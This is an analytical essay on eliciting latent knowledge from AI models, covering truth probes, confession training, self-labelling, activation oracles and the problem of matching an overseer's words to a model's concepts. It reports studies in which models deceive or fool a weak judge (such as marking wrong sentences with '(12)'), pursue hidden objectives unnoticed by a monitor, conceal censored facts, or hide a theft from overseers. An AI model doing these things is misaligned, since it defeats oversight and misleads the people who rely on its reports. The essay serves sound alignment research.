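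The Alice case is a simple example of the human simulator problem. A person's beliefs are also roughly consistent, so a model's representation of Alice's beliefs can pass any consistency test that the truth would pass. Burns had suggested that a model would contain few enough such representations to examine one by one. Farquhar and colleagues disagreed, because representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict text from the internet.

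### Models that answer wrongly on cue

Mallen and colleagues built models whose stated answers they knew to be unreliable. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". For example, if the prompt for an addition problem contained "Bob", the models were trained to accept a sum whose first digit was one too high.

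They then trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The rules "report the truth" and "report what the model is about to say" give the same answers in Alice's prompts and differ only in Bob's. The test therefore directly checks whether training naturally finds the truth, and the probes mostly did track it. The score was the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, which is 0.5 for guessing. A probe trained on Bob's answers scored 0.53 on average, and one trained on right answers in Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The best kind of probe closed 75% of that gap, which puts it at about 0.79. It closed 89% when the test questions weren't harder than the training ones.

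Those probes had correct labels for the easy questions. The unlabelled method of Burns and colleagues, trained on all the examples, covered only 15%.

Mallen and colleagues knew the truth because they could do the sums or look up the answers. A patient person with a calculator could have done the same, ignoring any mention of Bob. The experiment therefore couldn't distinguish a probe that reports the truth from a human simulator, which reports what a careful person would believe. It does show that a model can retain a fact it isn't stating, and that easy examples can help find it, but it offers only an analogy for facts that no person could have stated.

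### A student that outdoes its teacher

*Weak-to-strong generalisation* means training a strong model on a weaker model's flawed answers, in the hope that it learns the intended task without copying the mistakes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), from OpenAI, used small models as stand-ins for human overseers. GPT-4 came close to GPT-3.5's performance on language tasks when trained on labels from a model of about GPT-2's ability, with an added training term that favoured confident answers.

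This test can detect a student that simulates its teacher, because an exact copy would repeat all the teacher's mistakes. But the researchers graded the student against answers supplied by people, so a student that simulates people would go undetected. Human mistakes may also be easier to copy than a small model's, because GPT-4 was trained on an enormous amount of human writing, including most common misconceptions, before the researchers trained it on the labels.

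*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives mathematical limits on the student's errors. The student is held back mainly by the quality of the teacher and the choice of training objective, and too much training makes it fit the teacher's mistakes. With a human teacher, the student would then become more like the human simulator.

### Letting a model label its own questions

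Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a model label its own training questions. Their method searches for a set of labels $D$ with a high score

$$U(D) = \alpha\,P(D) - I(D),$$

where $P(D)$ measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, $I(D)$ counts contradictions, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. (Two different answers to the same maths problem can't both be right, for instance.) The search begins with a few random labels, typically eight. It adds or revises one at a time, repairs contradictions, and keeps changes that raise the score, along with a few that lower it early on. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the result.

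On questions about school maths and common misconceptions, this did as well as training on the right answers. Careful people can answer both kinds of question correctly, so a good human simulator would also have done well.

Another of their tasks, which is much more revealing, gave the model two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which one the man wrote. The correct answers came from the bloggers' self-reported gender. Five human annotators were right about 60% of the time. The self-labelled model was right 80% of the time, the same as a model trained on the true labels. A human simulator would have scored about 60%, so the method wasn't reproducing the annotators' opinion.

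That is the best evidence so far that honesty can extend past what an overseer can judge. But the bloggers knew their own sex, and a lot of writing on the internet identifies its author's sex, so the model could have learned the connection from examples. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), which explains mathematically why mutually predictable answers tend to be accurate, similarly notes that the search uses no labels but the pipeline as a whole is semi-supervised, because the pretrained model has already learned from human data. That data doesn't include whether the camera in the vault is showing a recording.

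The method also depends on the model naturally settling on the wanted concept. Wen and colleagues made up a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model which of two poems was better. It did no better than guessing.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a range of such methods, though not the full method of Wen and colleagues, under less favourable conditions. When the prompt said that a character agreed with one of two maths solutions, most methods' accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than five. When the task was to judge whether statements from a fact-checking website were true, nearly every method sorted them by political leaning instead. The methods were also about as confident on political value judgements,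 which have no agreed right answer, as on maths, so an overseer couldn't use their confidence to identify the questions they couldn't answer.

One result favoured carry-over. The researchers trained a probe only on statements about which of two numbers is larger and used it to pick out malicious computer commands. In a model with 70 billion parameters, it scored 0.87 on the same scale as the Alice and Bob probes. No other method scored above 0.75 when nearly all its training examples were harmless. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the same kind of probe scored only 0.67. The larger model may represent truth in a more general way, but two models are weak evidence of a trend.

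Canavan and colleagues could see all these failures because they had the right answers for a test set. They warn that in real use, such as detecting illegal conduct that people wouldn't notice, a method could be failing without anyone knowing until something went badly wrong.

### Rewarding a model for owning up

Training can also aim at honesty directly. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how OpenAI trains a model to follow its answer with a confession, a report on whether it did what it was asked. A judge rewards the confession only for honesty, and the model keeps the reward for its answer even if it cheated to get it.

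Barak and colleagues argue that honesty can be the easiest way to earn the reward even if the judge is easy to fool. Suppose a model has cheated on a test, and a false denial would get past the judge half the time. The model could instead confess and point to how it cheated. If the judge can confirm this more than half the time, confessing earns more reward on average.

In one experiment, the model had to alternate between sentences of 12 and 18 words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to put "(12)" after sentences of the wrong length, and the judge got worse at spotting failures. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet their accuracy rose to nearly 100%, because a judge that misses a sentence of the wrong length can still verify the mistake when a confession identifies it.

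A human simulator that could count would have passed, and the explanation for the success holds only if the judge can confirm the admission. Suppose the model running the vault has hidden a theft so well that nobody could confirm it even after being told. An honest confession would then earn no more reward than a denial, so the argument gives no reason to expect one. The model might still confess out of habit. The judge needs no answer key, so OpenAI could train for confessions across all its tasks, and a model that has confessed in millions of checkable cases might do it everywhere.

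There is some evidence that honesty carries over. Training generally made models more likely to admit misbehaviour on tests unlike the training tasks, though results got worse on a test of deliberate underperformance, mostly in borderline cases. Models were less likely to confess when they had failed out of confusion than when they had broken the rules on purpose. Barak and colleagues add that a model may answer every question it is asked and still not reveal a problem that people didn't think to ask about.

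*Spilling the Beans* (2025) tested whether honesty carries over to a more distant kind of question. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to admit factual mistakes when asked. They then gave it hidden objectives to pursue without a monitor noticing, and questioned it afterwards. It tended to confess the details, even when instructed to conceal them. The researchers knew the truth because they had set the objectives. An observer who saw only well-disguised work might have suspected nothing, so a human simulator could well have failed this test. But the model's instructions stated the objective in plain words, so the model only had to repeat something it had read. That is easier than translating an unfamiliar computation into a statement about a diamond.

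Some models already hide facts without an experimenter setting them up to do so. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses language models that censor certain topics. Asking such a model to classify its own response detected lies well. General honesty training slightly improved one model and did not improve another. Someone has to know the censored facts to mark these tests, so a well-informed human simulator would pass them.

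### Reading answers from activations

If a model's words are unreliable, an overseer might do better to read its activations. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) trained probes to separate honest from dishonest conditions on questions about common misconceptions, then tested them on exam questions. After fine-tuning, the probes scored above 0.99 in four of five models, compared with 0.725 to 0.838 for probes on the same models before fine-tuning. According to the paper, the improvement may reflect traces left by the fine-tuning and doesn't prove that the probes track honesty.

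*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) describes a simple way to expose lie-detecting probes that track the wrong thing. The prompt asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so the model follows the prompt by making false statements. Many probes fail this test, which suggests that they track whether a statement follows the prompt. A human simulator that knows the facts would easily tell which of these statements are true, so these probes fall short of a fairly easy standard.

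*Activation oracles*, a more ambitious approach, are language models that receive another model's activations and answer questions about them in ordinary language, similar to the reporter in ELK. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained them for four models on about a million examples. For a small model, this took only ten hours on a single high-end chip. But *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that they are hard to evaluate, because an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from the text alone. Such an oracle resembles a human simulator that answers from the footage. To detect this, researchers need questions whose answers the model has worked out but the text doesn't reveal, and they need another way to know those answers.

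### Trusting instruments that agree

Scientists trust many instruments whose readings they can't check with their own eyes, so it may seem unfair to demand more of an AI system. In a 1981 essay on microscopes, the philosopher Ian Hacking argued that this trust is reasonable. Electron and fluorescence microscopes work by different physical processes, yet both show the same small dense bodies in blood platelets. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if both produced the same false image. Hacking also described metal grids that technicians draw at a visible size and then shrink until the pattern is too small to see with the naked eye. A microscope shows the same pattern they drew.

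By the same reasoning, an overseer could believe an answer she can't check if a probe, a confession and a self-labelled model all gave it. Mallen and colleagues make the modest version of this case, that a method can be useful without being more accurate than existing sources, provided it makes different mistakes. Suppose each of three methods is right 80% of the time on yes-no questions. If their errors are independent and all three agree, the chance that they are right is

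$$\frac{0.8^3}{0.8^3 + 0.2^3} \approx 98.5\%.$$

If they all make the same mistakes, agreement adds nothing and the chance stays at 80%.

So far the evidence points to shared mistakes. Farquhar and colleagues compared the method of Burns and colleagues with a standard statistical technique that doesn't use consistency. In every case they examined, the two methods agreed more often than independent methods of the same accuracy would have. Canavan and colleagues found that combining the verdicts of many probes only partly protected against misleading features. A probe and a confession also draw on the same model, trained on the same data, and both may well track what people would believe.

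Physics explains how each kind of microscope forms an image, and therefore which errors it could share with another kind. No comparable theory exists for probes or confessions. Models can also change in response to being checked, whereas blood platelets don't change in response to being observed. Developers who train a model until its probe and its confession agree may teach it to satisfy both checks.

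The reply is right that trust doesn't always require checking each answer. But to justify that trust, the methods would need a test like Hacking's grid, using facts that someone knows but human judges reliably get wrong, as with the blog posts. If several methods beat people on many such tasks and made different mistakes, their agreement about the diamond would be good evidence, though the overseer would still be assuming that the vault's model hadn't learned to fool all of them.

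## Whether the overseer's words pick out the intended fact

A probe, a confession and a self-labelled model could all indicate that the diamond is in the vault, but their agreement would be little evidence of that if "diamond" had come to stand for something else. Putnam and Burge explained how a person's words can refer to elms or arthritis even if she can't recognise either. With an AI system, somebody must also match the overseer's word to something inside the model, whose concepts may be quite different from the overseer's.

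Christiano and colleagues admit in the ELK report that they have no precise account of how the overseer's picture of the world matches the model's, or of why a match should exist at all. Their intuition is that both pictures predict well because both correspond to the same reality. An honest reporter would go from the model's picture to that reality, then to the overseer's picture. The researchers think their work can proceed without a general theory, because they can use cases where the right match is obvious.

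They built one such case in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. Its inhabitants can't see single cells, only the number of live cells in large squares. They talk about an object called D, which has a size of 5 and moves diagonally. The predictor models every cell, so an honest reporter finds a D by looking for the five-cell pattern that players call a glider. The inhabitants have never seen that pattern, but "D" still refers to it. Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* later used the same toy world to show how one might find a glider in a model of the cells, and suggested that the method would also work for finding "strawberry" in a model of quantum fields.

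### Conditions on a question

In place of a definition of knowledge, the ELK report lists features that would together be strong evidence that a model knew a better answer than the one it gave. Four of them concern the question and its words:

- The question is unambiguously about something "out there" in the world, both in the present case and in the training examples.
- The two answers are very different.
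- The thing in question has observable effects, which the human roughly understands.
- The model understands how people use the words, including in hypothetical cases, and would answer correctly wherever the human could work out the truth.

The remaining features connect the fact to how well the model predicts. Predicting well depends on the fact, something in the model's computation tracks it, and this tracking improves the model's prediction in the case at hand.

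All of these features can be present even when a theft from the SmartVault is perfectly concealed. The question "Is the diamond still in the room?" is about a particular stone, "yes" and "no" are very different answers, and the model knows how people talk about diamonds. The overseer's checking power is still 0, because the footage looks the same to her whether or not a thief has taken the diamond.

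The overseer may be unable to check the answer even when the condition about observable effects is met. She knows what a diamond in the vault would look like on camera, but Christiano and colleagues add that other things she doesn't understand may also affect what she observes, and a concealed theft is one of them.

The list is meant to identify failures, not to give the overseer a way to check answers. A case with all these features is one where the model has given her a worse answer than it could have. Christiano and colleagues write that human judgment is the ultimate arbiter of whether the model really knew. This works in a hypothetical case because whoever invents the case decides where the diamond is, but the overseer of a real vault can't settle the matter that way.

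### Miasma, a chair and a strawberry

Some questions are less clear than the one about the diamond. Suppose an overseer believes that bad air, or miasma, causes the flu, while her AI system models viruses. Ten people fall ill after a party, and she asks whether miasma was present. Christiano and colleagues think the system ought to say yes, because something real causes the pattern she uses the word to explain. If a bioterrorist had found the guest list and poisoned everyone on it, it ought to say no. But they describe the boundaries as fuzzy and would never accept miasma as a convincing counterexample, because her idea of it isn't rich enough to support unambiguous statements.

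Whether "yes" is true after the first party depends on how "miasma" gets its meaning. If it means whatever usually makes people fall ill together, as "water" in 1750 meant whatever filled the lakes, then the virus makes "yes" true. If it means a poisonous vapour from rotting matter, then miasma doesn't exist and the true answer is "no" after both parties. Her own use of the word may not decide between these meanings. She also can't tell the parties apart, since all she sees is ten sick people. Even a true "yes" could mislead her into draining a swamp to prevent more illness.

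The ship of Theseus is a puzzle about whether a ship remains the same ship after people have replaced all its parts. Christiano and colleagues apply it to a chair and an AI system that describes the world as constantly changing physical fields. The overseer asks whether this is the chair she was sitting on a minute ago. The events of that minute determine the answer. If nobody touched the chair, the system should say yes, even though nothing in its own description stays the same. If somebody secretly swapped it for an identical chair, the answer is no.

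If somebody replaced a chair one tiny piece at a time, there may be no true answer to whether it is still the same chair until people agree on what "same" should mean. But there is a true answer to why it looks the same, and "because nothing has happened to it" is wrong. The overseer can't learn this by looking at the chair, since whoever replaced the pieces chose them to match. She would need a recording or a witness she had reason to trust.

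In the third case, an AI system makes a strawberry on a plate from scratch. Ordinary usage doesn't settle whether it is really a strawberry, because nobody has had to decide which arrangements of atoms count, so Christiano and colleagues don't expect that question to have a correct answer. They would ask instead why the strawberry is there. An ordinary strawberry came from a plant that grew from the seed of another plant, and so on back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything strange. This strawberry either has such a history or doesn't, but the overseer couldn't tell which by examining the fruit, and if she relied on the system's account, she would be back to trusting the system.

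They would accept the explanation that the atoms of the manufactured strawberry "randomly coalesced", or that something happened that the overseer can't understand. The first explanation is false, because the system arranged the atoms on purpose, but the overseer can still learn from it that the ordinary history didn't occur. An answer can therefore meet their standard without being true, as long as it distinguishes the normal explanation from all the others.

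The same standard explains the example of Bob, whose brain contains tiny machines. When Alice asks him for a random number, he says 7 because of something the machines did. "Randomness" is an acceptable explanation, because nobody expected a better one. When she asks him for the capital of France, he says Paris, and people would explain this by saying he learned it and remembers it. If a machine has replaced the part of his brain that remembers this and chosen the word for him, "because he learned it at school" is unambiguously wrong.

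### The case for narrow questions

Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that narrow elicitation is enough to deploy powerful AI safely. If AI systems keep people safe and give them room to become wiser, people can postpone the hard questions about what they want. Until then, they need answers only to mundane questions about whether they are alive and well.

Cameras could show people living normal, happy lives even if the footage were a recording, or the people in it were actors, automata built to look human, or the original people with tiny computers controlling some of their neurons. In each case, the footage looks normal only because somebody has worked to make it look that way. The overseer needs to know whether it looks normal for the ordinary reason, which is that the people are fine and the cameras work. She doesn't need to understand how somebody made it look normal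 otherwise.

Christiano and colleagues argue that once it is unclear whether people are alive, healthy or happy, something has already gone wrong, so the overseer can reject the plan without ruling on the unclear case. This makes borderline cases less of a problem than they seem. The precaution is sensible, but an overseer who rejected every plan with an ambiguous result would also reject some good medicine, because doctors and families already disagree about whether some patients on life support are alive. She would also depend on the reporter to identify ambiguous cases.

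*Implications of automated ontology identification* also addresses this point. It argues that no method can learn from a limited set of easy cases and come with a safety guarantee for the hard ones. The argument assumes that a true boundary separates the cases where the answer is yes from those where it is no. According to the essay, anyone who denies this is saying that there is no fact of the matter about the questions, which leaves nothing for a guarantee to be about. But the boundary doesn't have to cover every case. The swapped chair can fall clearly on one side of it while the chair replaced piece by piece falls on neither, and narrow elicitation needs answers only in cases like the first.

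Restricting the questions has a larger drawback. Christiano and colleagues accept that important events may be so far beyond human understanding that people can't ask about them at all. An overseer can use narrow elicitation to learn that the people on camera are really dead, but not to distinguish random noise from a clever plan that works for reasons she doesn't understand.

For example, a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips chooses a ten-second advertisement for the overseer to watch. Five years later, the overseer decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes herself to making them. She could not have noticed anything wrong at any point, so she had no reason to ask about the advertisement.

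As a remedy, Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing this future with others that looked equally good to her in advance. Suppose she could have watched any of a hundred advertisements and had no preference among them. If 99 of the resulting versions of her think little of paperclips, their opinion should outweigh that of the hundredth. The idea is attractive because nobody has to understand how the manipulation works, but it requires accurate predictions of what all hundred versions would think.

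Majorities can also be wrong. Suppose most changes to the air's mix of gases would slowly drive people mad, with no symptom an observer would notice in time. Comparing many possible atmospheres would then favour the opinions of mad people. In such cases, Christiano and colleagues would give more weight to the conditions humans are adapted to. They call the whole approach their current best guess and say that finding out whether it is viable will take a lot of work.

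### Leaving the harder questions to a later self

If people put off the hard questions, an AI system still has to act now in ways that will turn out well by standards nobody has worked out yet. Christiano and colleagues propose defining those standards through a chain of delegates.

An overseer first considers versions of herself a day from now. One exists if the system locks the door tonight, and another if it doesn't. She asks about each and finds, say, that the second has missed a meal, so she prefers to hand her decisions to the first. That version then picks the delegate she trusts most, who picks another, and so on for a long time. A delegate may also choose someone else who seems wiser. The system takes the action it predicts the last delegate would like best.

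Each choice is small, because it takes little wisdom to see whether tomorrow's self is fed and unharmed. Later delegates have had time to learn, so they can judge matters the overseer doesn't yet understand. Christiano and colleagues also keep the person who evaluates a future separate from the people living in it. Otherwise the system could earn a good evaluation by making the inhabitants easy to please.

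However, the delegates don't exist when the system acts, so the overseer has to rely on the model's predictions of what tomorrow's self would say. Deferring gives her access to better judgment than her own if the model is honest, but a model that answers as a human simulator would can invent a long chain of well-fed delegates who approve of whatever action the system selects.

In footnote 72 of the ELK report, Christiano and colleagues suggest improving the choice with a debate between two powerful AI systems about which person should be the delegate. Each debater would ultimately justify its predictions by asking the model questions. The last step is therefore another answer from the model, whereas in the prime-counting debate it was a division that the judge could do herself. If the model's answer that tomorrow's self is safe is false, the debaters may repeat it in good faith, and they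 won't expose the error however skilled they are at refuting each other.

Deferring therefore adds judgment but doesn't check the model. Christiano and colleagues don't claim that it does. They assume from the start that ELK has been solved, and they list honest answers about predicted futures among the conditions for a good outcome.

They do answer a different worry, that small mistakes by each delegate could add up along the chain and lead to a terrible outcome. They reply that ordinary life carries the same risk, because the choices people make each day affect who they will be tomorrow. People's hope of eventually reaching good conclusions therefore depends on the same kind of "bucket brigade". They add that people can grow slowly and carefully with or without AI.

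This reply deals well with human mistakes, since nobody can grow wiser without making them. But in ordinary life each day's self really exists and can find out that the previous day's self was wrong. If she was mistaken about having food in the house, she goes hungry. The system predicts the chain of selves before anyone has lived the first day of it, so nobody has yet had the experiences that would correct their mistakes. How much this matters depends on how much detail the predictions must contain. Christiano and colleagues expect the system to need very little, because it can keep people safe and keep their options open without knowing what they will eventually want.

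### Caring about ghosts and trees

The chain of delegates depends on the assumption that "safe" and "fed" refer to something in the model's picture of the future. John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* (2020) treats that assumption as the main conceptual obstacle to AI alignment.

Wentworth imagines a person who chooses actions by their expected value under her own model of the world. She mostly cares about *latent variables*, things she infers rather than observes directly, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. She cares how these things really are. For example, she may hope that someone she knew who went missing ten years ago is living happily, even though she will never find out.

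An overseer may care about something that doesn't exist, such as the happiness of ghosts. She wants the ghosts to be happy, and merely believing that they are would not satisfy her. But the word "ghost" has a role only in her picture of the world, and an AI system can find nothing outside that picture that the word refers to. "Tree" is different because trees are a repeating pattern, and studying one helps to predict the next. Even an alien with a radically different picture of the world could notice that pattern. *The pointers problem* is to say which things in the world, or in another model of it, correspond to the latent variables in someone's model, and what "correspond" means.

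In one of Wentworth's examples, an AI system shows a person pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. Some of these worlds contain a genocide in a country she rarely hears about. She gives a low rank to the few worlds where mass graves appear in the pictures and doesn't notice the genocide in the rest. The system concludes that she wants massacres kept out of the news. Her verdicts depend on what the pictures show, so her checking power is low. Wentworth points out that this diagnosis already assumes a solution to the pointers problem, because her estimate can be wrong only if "genocide" refers to something in those worlds.

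He is right about the order of the two problems, although the first is easy in this example. People killed in a hidden massacre are dead, so her word applies to them whether or not she sees a photograph. Christiano and colleagues regard the pointers problem as essentially the same as their problem of matching a model's concepts to a person's, but they limit themselves to words like this one, and narrow elicitation excludes words like "ghost" and "miasma".

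Wentworth's deeper difficulty is that an AI system that uses the person's picture of the world inherits her mistakes, but the things she cares about may not appear in a better picture. A reviewer of the essay replies that people don't have one fixed picture, because they learn. On this view, a person starts with a loose outline of the world that leaves many details open. Every detailed theory she might come to accept must include a map from its own states back to that outline, and her values apply to the outline. This explains how someone could care about trees both before and after learning about cells, but not how to find out what a person's outline is. An outline that includes ghosts will also still be hard to satisfy.

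*Natural Latents* (2025) offers some mathematical support for optimism about concepts such as trees. Two agents can make the same predictions and still have very different internal concepts, a possibility associated with the philosopher W. V. Quine. The paper gives conditions under which one agent can guarantee that its latent variables are a function of the other's, whatever the other's concepts are. The guarantee is robust to the conditions holding only approximately. The paper also cites the fact that language works at all as evidence that people's concepts largely converge. Such a theorem would help with the gap that Christiano and colleagues admitted by showing that a right translation exists for some words, though the overseer would still have to find out whether her reporter was using it.

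### Strawberries and buttons

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, argued that the difficulty lies in the training examples. His Arbital essay *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* describes an AI system whose task is to put a strawberry on a pedestal. To teach the system what a strawberry is, one person places objects in front of a webcam, and another presses a button whenever she sees something that looks like a strawberry.

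The overseer uses the word "strawberry" correctly, but the system learns from her button presses, which come at the end of a chain of causes: a strawberry grows on a farm, someone puts it on the pedestal, she sees it, she decides what it is, and she presses the button. The system could learn to bring about any step in that chain. It might make a plastic strawberry that fools her, or a small robot that runs over and presses the button.

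When the overseer makes mistakes, her labels match later links in the causal chain better than they match the intended fact. In Yudkowsky's example, the overseer slips on a banana peel and presses the button while a scarf is on the pedestal. Suppose this happens 5 times in 10,000 examples. A system that has learned "strawberry" predicts 9,995 of the labels correctly, while one that has learned "whatever gets the button pressed" can predict them all if it notices the banana peel. The problem gets worse with more intelligent systems, because they can model her mistakes in more detail.

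Experiments don't help the system either. If it makes a plastic strawberry to test whether plastic ones count, the button will indicate that they do. Yudkowsky therefore suggests that before it acts, it ask her in words which of two concepts she meant. He also considers having it stay close to the examples, for instance by buying the same brand of strawberry from the same supermarket. Another idea is to forbid it from using its model of her psychology when it learns the concept. He worries that a very capable system would rebuild that model inside some complicated "property" of the strawberry, but he doesn't think the problem looks impossible.

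Christiano and colleagues agree about the underlying problem but worry less about bad labels than about different reporters that would fit even perfect labels equally well. To deal with bad labels, they suggest having an AI critic point out how a label might be wrong. They also suggest that developers find the few examples that most influence what the reporter learns, then recheck or discard them.

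### Perfect checks on a word that has drifted

Better checking would help with most of the difficulties so far, but it can't correct a change in the meaning of the question. From 1889 to 2019, a kilogram was defined as the mass of a particular metal cylinder kept near Paris. Over a century, the cylinder and its official copies came to differ by about 50 micrograms, though by definition the cylinder's mass was still exactly one kilogram. Scientists could compare them very precisely, but they couldn't tell from the comparisons whether the cylinder had lost mass or the copies had gained it.

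Suppose an overseer has a device that always determines whether an answer is true, but over years of retraining, "diamond" has come to mean, in both the model and the device, anything that looks like a diamond on the vault's camera. After a concealed theft, the model still answers "yes, the diamond is there", and the device confirms it because the answer is true in the new sense of the word. The overseer wants to know whether the real diamond is there, and on that question she accepts true and false answers alike, so her checking power is 0.

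For Christiano and colleagues, this case breaks the first condition on their list, because the question is no longer about the same thing as in the training examples. Narrow elicitation can't be sufficient for safety if the meanings of its words change like this. Asking why the footage looks normal might reveal the problem, unless the meaning of "normal" has changed too. Drift would also affect the delegates. Each might check perfectly that the next is "safe", but by a slightly different standard from the previous delegate's, until the last is safe only in a sense that would horrify the first.

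Some drift in meaning, however, is an improvement. "Fish" once covered whales, and people who learned more about whales were right to change what the word meant. Delegates who revise what they mean by "happy" may have learned something too. But the overseer can't tell learning from corruption by checking the answers, because both produce answers that are true in the new sense.

The case supports Wentworth most directly. A system with perfect information about the wrong variable would be no more useful to the overseer than one with poor information about the right variable, and it might pursue the wrong variable more effectively. On Yudkowsky's account, perfect checks that used the original meaning would remove the slips and the plastic strawberries from the labels. If the checks used the drifted meaning, clean labels would teach the system the wrong concept more reliably than careless labels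 would.

An overseer can look for drift by creating a fact herself. She could take the diamond out of the vault, leave a glass copy on the pedestal and ask whether the diamond is still there. If the device confirms a "yes", the word has changed its meaning. This test catches only the changes that show up in thefts she knows how to stage.
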